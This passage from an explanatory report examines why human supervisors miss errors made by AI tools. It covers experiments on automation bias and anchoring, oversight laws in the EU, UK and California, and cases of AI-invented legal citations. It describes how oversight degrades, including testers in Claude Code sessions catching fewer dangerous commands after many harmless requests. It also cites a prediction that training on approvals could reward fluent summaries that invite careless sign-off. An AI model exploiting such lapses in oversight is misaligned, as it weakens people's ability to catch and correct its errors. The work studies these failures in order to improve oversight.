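The second experiment, with 485 participants, gave some of them 30 seconds for each problem. Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments and looked at cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants rejected its answer and found the right one in 20 per cent of these cases overall, but in only 6 per cent under time pressure. In another 14 per cent of the cases under time pressure, they resisted the chatbot's answer but still got the problem wrong. A hurried supervisor can likewise suspect an error and fail to correct it, although some of these participants may have run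 out of time, which also counted as wrong.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, were harder to mislead. This suggests that ability helps, but these differences are correlations. The participants were also solving puzzles for themselves. Nobody had asked them to supervise the chatbot, and nobody would hold them responsible for its mistakes.

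### Reading with a number in mind

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number seen, can affect people even when they make an effort. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Suppose an essay deserves 14 out of 20 and the tool suggests 9. A teacher who is saving effort submits 9. A teacher anchored to the tool's suggestion reads the essay, notices merits the tool missed, and submits 11. The student still loses three points, even though this teacher has worked hard and can defend the mark, and the log records an override.

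The averages from the Greek experiment can't distinguish these two teachers. The Belgian graders whose marks moved closer together could also have been either anchored or saving time. To tell which, a researcher could show half the graders the suggested mark at the start and the other half only after they entered a provisional mark, then let both groups revise. Reading times would show whether the first group skimmed. If they read for as long as the second group and still ended up closer to the suggestion, anchoring would be the likelier explanation.

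A machine's comments can also influence where people look, which may be why the developers Tufano and colleagues studied tended to comment on the lines an automated review had marked.

### Trust after a run of correct answers

A supervisor who has seen a tool get many cases right has some reason to trust it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

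*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have learned which radiologists could catch an error.

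These figures compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones, not assisted radiologists with unassisted ones. They also don't show how much of the deference came from the ten correct suggestions, which would require a comparison with radiologists who had not seen them first. In Claude Code sessions, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many harmless requests. This also suggests that a run of good outputs makes supervisors less watchful, but the decline could have other causes.

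Ten correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. If its errors are independent, a tool that is wrong 26 per cent of the time will still get ten cases in a row right about once in 20 attempts (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even 100 correct answers in a row do not rule out an error rate of 3 per cent, because a tool with that rate would also achieve this about once in 20 attempts.

In ordinary work, a supervisor also doesn't know which answers were correct, only which ones they accepted. The teacher who catches 40 per cent of errors corrects 20 of the 50 wrong marks in 1,000 scripts. If the teacher changes no correct marks and assumes the other 980 are right, the model seems to be wrong 2 per cent of the time instead of 5. A teacher who read less closely would find fewer errors and think even better of the model. Trust based on a supervisor's own approvals can therefore grow without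 any improvement in the tool.

### Two checks that are weaker than one

People may also check less because they believe somebody else has checked or will check. A developer may rely on an automated review and the project's tests, while the colleague who wrote those tests relies on the developer. The two overseers in the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe could fail in this way.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of faults. Two such reviewers would together catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if neither relaxed and the faults one missed were no harder than the rest for the other to catch. But if each relaxed because the other was also checking, and caught 35 per cent, together they would catch about 58 per cent (1 − 0.65 × 0.65), slightly less than one reviewer working alone.

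A reviewer's belief that someone has already checked the work is easy to confuse with trust in the machine. An experiment could separate them by giving two groups of reviewers the same code, written by a model, and telling only one group that a colleague had already approved it. The model's record would be the same for both groups, so if the group told about the approval found fewer faults, the belief in an earlier check would explain the difference. The developers who found few of the faults that GPT-4 had missed may have had such a belief about the automated review, but their experiment did not test this.

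### Recommendations that favour men

A supervisor can read carefully and still accept biased advice, because they share the bias or don't regard it as an error. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The study began with 528 people in Italy and Germany who acted as applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, as a proxy for work performance. They also received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back.

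The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair model and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. Those shown recommendations also saw how each characteristic had influenced them, and the researchers warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

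The professionals were as likely to follow the generic models as the fair ones, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic models. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, 60 per cent of the professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and they tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode fair recommendations to suit their own discriminatory preferences, so overrides can introduce bias as well as remove it.

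The Commission has described the result in two compatible ways. Its EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow a fair system as an unfair one. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, and choosing at random between two applicants would match it half the time. The professionals seem to have given the advice little weight, and no less when they knew that it could discriminate.

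Some of them may not have wanted to correct it. In tests during development, the generic hiring model predicted performance correctly 91 per cent of the time and the fair one 85 per cent, so a professional who wanted the best-performing applicant had a reason to follow the generic model. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. This is a problem of fitting intentions rather than attention, and people who disagree about what counts as an error won't all correct the same things.

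A 2025 University of Washington experiment compared people's choices with and without biased AI advice. In each of four rounds, participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants first chose without a recommendation, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants' choices reflected the bias in the recommendations.

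Because the candidates were equally qualified, a participant who followed a biased recommendation made no visible mistake in any one round. The bias shows only across many decisions, as it does when marks are slightly too harsh for one group of students.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

The supervisors discussed so far had the skill to find the errors, whether or not they used it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can take that skill away. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of her argument, operators lose more of their skills and their awareness of what is going on as a system becomes able to do more, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. The system handles the routine cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones, which demand the most skill.

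A marking tool could weaken a teacher's skill at marking. Suppose a teacher used to mark 300 essays a term and now marks only the 15 that the tool flags as doubtful. Those 15 are harder than average, and the teacher has to judge them without reading the other 285, which used to show what ordinary work at that level looks like. The teacher gets 95 per cent less practice but is still responsible for all 300 marks.

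Loss of skill is different from loss of awareness. An experienced developer who takes over from a coding agent halfway through a task may still program well but not know what the agent has changed. Half an hour of reading could fix that, whereas a developer who can no longer trace a fault through a program needs months of practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on both problems. In one case, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

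Some evidence on lasting skill loss comes from medicine. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI during endoscopy, a camera examination inside the body, can become worse at diagnosing without it. If so, this would matter to any school or firm whose supervisors must sometimes work without AI.

But doctors' unaided performance can fall for other reasons. Their patients may differ from those they saw before, or their workload may have grown, so a convincing test needs a comparison with similar doctors who never used the AI. Doctors who have come to expect alerts may also watch less closely when they work without the AI, and that habit might disappear faster than a lost skill would return. A decline in unaided work does suggest that a doctor has become a weaker check on the AI, since recognising an abnormality the AI missed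 takes the same skill as finding one unaided, but it doesn't show that patients fare worse while the AI is running.

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Newman and colleagues at Microsoft cite this phrase in describing the debate over whether people should keep reviewing code. The phrase comes from a position paper that reports no new experiment, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to do their own work. For example, one study found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with a language model. That doesn't show that people who check a machine's essays become worse at checking them.

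One could object that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

The objection is stronger in some jobs than in others, because people adapt when they find out about their mistakes. A developer who approves faulty code may see the program fail the next day and learn what to look for, but a teacher who approves a mark that is too high will probably never hear about it.

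Weak supervision could also affect the AI system itself, because developers often train and evaluate these systems using people's reactions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a tired supervisor may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour more such summaries, which make careless approval easier still. This is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened to any product.

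Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. People learn to recognise a bad argument or a fragile piece of code partly by producing and correcting many of their own, and they also learn from one another's work. Newman and colleagues asked developers whether code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code since AI-assisted authoring began. Half agreed and 28 per cent disagreed. The survey recorded opinions and did not test skill. If the developers who agreed are right, a firm that relies on experienced reviewers now may have trouble replacing them in ten years.

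### What training can and can't change

Supervisors who have been taught which errors to expect may still miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

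The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the recommendations, but about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

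The trial shows that wrong advice from ChatGPT could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done worse. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether partly wrong advice made doctors perform worse than they would have alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases, again with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who had the training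 but not the display. Such a traffic light can only help when the other models recognise the error, and all three models in the British marking study often erred in the same direction.

Training is best suited to correcting mistaken beliefs. Teachers can learn that a well-phrased comment may come with a wrong mark, that the marking tool doesn't check sources, and that a hundred good suggestions don't rule out an error in the next one. Practice on work with known errors could also help supervisors spot mistakes. Training is less likely to prevent anchoring, because a teacher who knows about anchoring still sees the suggested mark first if the software displays it first.

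Other causes come mainly from how an employer arranges the work. A developer with 15 minutes for a change that takes an hour to understand will take shortcuts, however well trained. Two reviewers who each rely on the other need a clear division of responsibility. Professionals who disagree with their employer about whether a biased recommendation is an error need a rule on when to override it, and assurance that they won't lose pay for following it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise lists sufficient review time and fair working conditions as the organisation's responsibility, separately from training.

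Mitchell and colleagues recommend both kinds of remedy, including training that helps people notice when their own attention is fading. But a tired reviewer may not notice that they have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues observe that breaks, rotation and the separation of roles don't depend on the supervisor's judgement at the time, so they can still work when that judgement has deteriorated.

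Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they keep the expertise to evaluate its output. A teacher could mark one class's essays each term without the tool, but only if the school hasn't already reassigned the hours the tool was meant to save.

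## What do laws and professional rules require, and who answers for a missed error?

Laws on human oversight mostly regulate who the supervisor is and what that person may do. Few require a school to set aside the hours a teacher needs to keep marking one class by hand. None of the laws compared here sets a minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch.

### Which tools the AI Act covers

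The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Limante (2026) quotes the four purposes listed for education: deciding who gets a place, evaluating what students have learned, assessing the level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The rules for education and employment were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

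The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. A provider, usually the firm that develops the system, can claim an exemption if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not merely because a person must approve the output.

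The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples, classifies a tool that proposes grades as high-risk if the grades count towards a final evaluation. That would cover suggested marks like those in Canvas, even though the teacher submits them. A tool that only averages marks the teacher has already given is exempt, and a pronunciation tool whose feedback only the student uses falls outside the category.

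Whether an AI system counts as high-risk can also depend on when it is used. A proctor who already suspects a student of cheating may ask a system to confirm the suspicion without that system counting as high-risk, because the Commission treats the proctor's judgement as finished before the AI contributes. A confidently worded report could still sway what the proctor does next. Software that watches pupils' behaviour in corridors is outside the education category, but it could be high-risk under the Act's biometrics category if it identifies people remotely.

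At work, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. The European Commission's *Employment* also describes a ride-hailing platform where human oversight exists formally, but an algorithm alone sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change it. A system that scored developers' work to decide promotions would be listed as high-risk, but reviewing a pull request is not on either list.

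### Able to oversee, but with how much time?

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a system must be designed so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system.

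According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, employers and schools have their own duty as deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles therefore cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. They do less to ensure that supervisors can stay attentive and have good reasons to look for errors.

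Neither article mentions time, so a school can't learn from the text how many minutes the law requires. "Necessary support" could include time, though, and a school that allowed one minute for each long essay would have trouble arguing that it had supported its teachers.

The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it sounds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to raise awareness. A provider could put a warning on the screen, but wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training on language models.

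The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks make it harder for each person to rely on the other. No similar rule covers a suggested mark or a rejected job application.

The provider must assess its own system and declare that it meets the requirements, although most of the technical standards for this were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The deployer must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A school could do both and still not know how many wrong marks its teachers let through. Documentation may be even weaker, since IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps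 SMEs will miss* reports that firms asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. This gives a student or job applicant a reason to question the result, which may expose errors that the supervisor missed.

### When does a human review count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, but people usually keep the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so a firm can gain by adding a reviewer. Courts then have to decide whether the reviewer's part in the decision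 is real.

Uber drivers brought such a case in the Netherlands. Uber had told them it was closing their accounts for fraud, and they lost their income from the platform. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from the company spoke to them in person. Uber replied that a team in Kraków had reviewed the automated findings. The first court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

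The ruling comes close to distinguishing meaningful from nominal supervision. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and Uber had to show that its reviewers did more than sign off. However, the court did not measure how often the reviewers caught false accusations, so a team with authority and good training could pass this test and still miss most errors.

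In linked rulings on Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, the court also treated assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. In one of these disputes, a lower court had ordered Ola in March 2021 to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

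Uber did not comply with the April 2023 ruling, and in October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply (*Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, Eurofound, 2023). The penalty was for ignoring the order, so it doesn't show what a symbolic review would cost a firm that obeyed such an order.

In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank employee's final approval does not necessarily change that. The reasoning could extend to a firm that scores job applicants and has managers confirm the ranking, if the managers rely on it heavily enough.

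### The British and Californian tests

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the word "meaningful" into the law. A decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. The Act also allows organisations to make significant automated decisions in more situations than before, as long as people can learn about the decisions, comment on them, contest them and get human intervention.

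Parliament did not say how long a meaningful review takes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UK's data protection regulator also insists on meaningful human input, but that papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve it. Under the regulator's AI guidance, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other information and be able to go against it. If they routinely agree and can't show that they have genuinely assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated.

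Agreement alone would be a poor test, because a manager reviewing an excellent system should agree with it almost every time. The guidance therefore depends on the second condition, that reviewers can show what they did.

California dealt with AI-only firing decisions in a separate law in September 2026. The state's privacy regulations, approved a year earlier, cover a wider range of significant decisions, including those about jobs, education, housing and loans. They treat a business as having replaced human decision-making unless a person knows how to interpret the automated system's output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

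Under this definition, a manager must look at the application as well as the applicant's score, even if they have full authority to reject the score. This requirement is clearer than "meaningful", but a manager could meet it by reading the application with the score already in mind. The regulations apply to businesses, so they do not set a standard for marking in public schools. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027.

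### Protection for supervisors who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. It requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing so. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

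This addresses supervisors' reluctance to override a system, which the other laws largely leave to the employer. The EDPS points out that supervisors may hesitate because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A supervisor on a fixed-term contract, for example, may have all the controls the law requires but be afraid to use them.

The directive also requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, the platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how decisions made or supported by its systems affect workers. This requirement comes closer than the other laws to checking whether oversight works, though a platform could complete the evaluation without finding out which errors its supervisors missed.

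| Rule | What the supervisor must know | What they must be able to do | Time | What the organisation must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's limits, how to read its output, the risk of automation bias | Override, reverse or stop | Not mentioned, except as possible "support" | Provider's declaration of conformity, deployer's monitoring and logs |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Enough to reassess the case | Change the decision | No minimum | That the review was more than symbolic, if challenged |
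| UK Act of 2025 | Enough for "meaningful" involvement | Influence the decision | No minimum | That involvement was meaningful, if challenged |
| California's privacy regulations | How to interpret the output, and other relevant information | Change the decision | No minimum | That the person met all three conditions |
| Platform Work Directive | Enough to be competent, with training | Override without punishment | Enough staff for effective oversight | An evaluation of effects at least every two years |

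### Rules for examiners, teachers and programmers

Professional rules are sometimes more specific than the law. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, has said since 2024 that using AI as the sole marker does not comply with its rules. Under the rules of the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large British exam boards, teachers who mark coursework must review all of the work and decide the mark, whatever an AI tool suggests, and they remain responsible for that mark.

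This is stricter than requiring approval, because a teacher can approve a mark without reading the essay. The rule also limits how much time a tool can save. Belgian graders who looked at every answer worked about 23 per cent faster with a tool, according to Vanhoyweghen and colleagues. A school that hopes for a much larger gain may be counting on its teachers to read less than the rule requires.

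In 2020, Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise results after exams were cancelled, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so it could not have corrected the grades even if it had found flaws.

England's Department for Education gives more general advice in its policy on generative AI, telling teachers to check anything a tool produces for accuracy and suitability. The person who produces a document and their organisation remain professionally responsible for its quality, whatever tools they used. Including the organisation matters because a head teacher decides how many reports a teacher has to write and by when.

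The developers of the Linux operating system require the person who submits AI-assisted code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. An AI tool may not add the line in which a contributor certifies the right to submit the code. These rules give the submitter the first duty to check, as many of the Microsoft developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues wanted. The rules don't specify how the submitter should check, and someone who doesn't understand the code can still sign.

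### The moral crumple zone

Anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. EDPS quotes her as saying that the system's integrity is protected "at the expense of the nearest human operator". That person had limited control over what happened but was close enough to look responsible.

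One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public account focused on those mistakes. She argues that attention to the last human error can hide how the system's design, and years of flying with automation, made that error more likely.

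A teacher could end up in the same position. Suppose a school buys a marking tool, gives teachers two minutes per essay and tells parents that a qualified teacher approves every mark. If a parent then finds an invented source in an essay that got a top mark, the school can truthfully say that the teacher approved it. The teacher made an error, but the school chose the tool and set a pace at which nobody could have checked the sources.

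A person is in a moral crumple zone when they bear more of the blame than their control over the outcome warrants, and this shields someone else who had more control. Being blamed is not enough, because some people who are blamed did have control.

Between 2014 and 2019, a system in Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much support they received. Advisers at job centres had the authority to override the result, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. EDPS does not describe advisers being punished for the system's errors, but they had little control over the results and could have become a moral crumple zone if anyone had looked for someone to blame.

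### Invented citations and a partial refund

The idea that blaming people mainly protects the technology applies less well to lawyers who file court papers citing cases invented by a language model. In the best-known early case, Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 for citing six nonexistent decisions that came from ChatGPT. The lawyers had control over what they filed. Nobody had forced them to use ChatGPT, and they could have looked up each case first. They also stood by the citations even after the court questioned them.

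By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. Many involve people representing themselves, and not every decision imposes a penalty, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also does not show what share of legal filings contain invented cases.

Blame is harder to assign when several people sign a document. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prison case because a filing contained fake citations generated by ChatGPT. One lawyer had added the citations, and the other two had put their names on the filing without checking them. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had a policy on AI and had warned its lawyers about the risk. That outcome seems fair if the lawyers knew the rule and had enough time to check. But if a firm's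 billing targets leave no time for checking, a written policy could protect the firm from sanctions while its clients are still exposed to unchecked errors.

In an Australian case, the organisation paid instead. The government had commissioned a report from Deloitte, for about A$440,000, on an automated system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

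In this case Deloitte, which controlled the staffing, the tools and the deadline, bore part of the cost, at least in public. That is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, though outsiders can't tell how Deloitte treated the staff involved. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. But neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's had removed the false references before publication. An outside reader found them, and a report on a less contested subject might not have had such a reader.

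### Would liability make people check?

Personal responsibility can improve checking, but the effect seems to depend on what people have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people using an automated aid in a simulated task made fewer automation-related errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

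How well a penalty deters careless approval also depends on how likely someone is to find the error. Suppose one document in 20 contains an error that a check would catch, and the penalty for missing it is £5,000. A lawyer whose opponent has an 80 per cent chance of finding the error faces an average penalty of £200 per unchecked document (0.05 × 0.80 × £5,000). A teacher facing the same penalty but a 1 per cent chance of discovery faces an average of £2.50. An hour of checking could make financial sense for the lawyer, but the teacher's checking would have to depend on conscience or on someone else sampling the marks.

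These figures are invented, and people don't calculate their risks this way. In the Alabama case, the judge argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many cases to cite. That worry is reasonable, but the use of language models has also grown quickly, so the number of cases could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful.

Liability can also make supervisors object more often without improving their judgement. If a reviewer faces punishment for approving a fault but not for delaying sound code, it is safest for them to object whenever they are in doubt. In signal detection terms, the penalty changes response bias but not sensitivity. Punishing supervisors for overrides makes them object less. A fair rule would have to consider both missed faults and mistaken objections, and whether the supervisor had the time and information to avoid them.

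Developers also feel accountable to one another without the threat of punishment. In *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and found four motives for taking responsibility for code quality: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the code and concern for reputation. In simulated reviews with focus groups, responsibility moved from the author to the group when colleagues reviewed the code. This process broke down when a language model did the review, because an engineer can't be accountable to a model as they are to a colleague.

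The study was small and did not count faults, so it can't show that reviews by a model miss more of them. But it does suggest that replacing human reviews has a drawback that counting faults would not reveal. An author who expects a respected colleague to read the code may write and check it more carefully. Naming a responsible person on a form may not replace that expectation if that person never discusses the code with anyone.

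### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the policies are worse than having none. They "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", as Wilson and colleagues quote him, because an agency can point to the person who checks the algorithm to answer any objection and to avoid responsibility for the harm.

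Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the related practice of describing a system as having a "human in the loop" to make it look safe, without showing what the person achieves. They also point to legal incentives for it. A draft EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Under such a rule, a firm could reduce its liability by adding a person whose work made no difference.

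Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that case. A school, for example, would have to test whether teachers catch the marking tool's errors before promising parents that they will. The evidence in earlier sections partly supports his assumption that oversight will fail, since supervisors often miss many errors, but how many they miss varies widely with the task and conditions.

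The law has become harder to satisfy with a token human supervisor, which weakens Green's argument that oversight creates a loophole. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a supervisor doesn't exempt a high-risk system, and Article 14 requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements. The Amsterdam court looked at what Uber's reviewers did and refused to accept their presence as sufficient. But a deployer can still comply without knowing how many errors its supervisors catch, so these safeguards do little to answer Green's demand for evidence.

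EDPS accepts much of the criticism but wants to improve oversight rather than abandon it. It proposes that where supervisors rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations should presume the decision is automated and design their safeguards accordingly. A school whose teachers accept nearly every suggested mark would have to treat the tool as marking alone until the school had reason to think otherwise. Organisations would therefore lose some of the benefit of appointing a token reviewer. The presumption could also burden organisations whose supervisors often agree with the system because it is good, unless they could show this.

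In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto share the concern that human involvement may be symbolic, but they also question the trust that European law places in people. Human decisions can be biased or careless, and a rule that always favors them may block a better automated process. They ask whether human involvement should be judged by error rates and the quality of decisions, or whether it serves some other purpose.

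Keeping a teacher involved may well serve a purpose other than catching errors. A student who receives a failing mark may want a person to explain it, even if that person would never change it, and Swanson objected to an accurate comment reaching his pupil because he had not written or read it. Being able to question someone has value that a catch rate doesn't measure. But a school that keeps a teacher for this reason should not present the teacher as a check on the machine's errors, and the teacher should not have to answer for errors they had no means to find.

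## Which changes to the work help supervisors catch more errors?

A school that wants teachers to find a marking tool's errors, and not just be held responsible for them, can change what teachers see, when they see it and how much they have to check. Some changes help supervisors tell correct results from errors, while others only affect how often they object.

### Deciding before the machine answers

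A teacher who decides on a mark before seeing the suggested one at least makes that first judgment without being influenced by the suggestion. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. Other cognitive forcing functions delay the machine's answer or present questions about it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing devices with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Depending on the device, participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

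| Condition | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing device | 27% | 57% |

The devices more than tripled participants' success on the meals the AI got wrong, but made no real difference overall. The averages imply that on the other meals, participants succeeded about 67 per cent of the time with a device and 72 per cent without one. With a device, they resisted more bad suggestions but made less use of good ones, which were three times as common.

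The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants who liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so a school shouldn't choose a device by asking teachers which they prefer.

Later tests with language models are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82 per cent, while those who could use the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Diagnosing first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, which was not statistically significant. The delay rose to 92 seconds, which was significant, when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.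 The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so doctors gained by following it, and the trial shows little about how well they would catch its errors.

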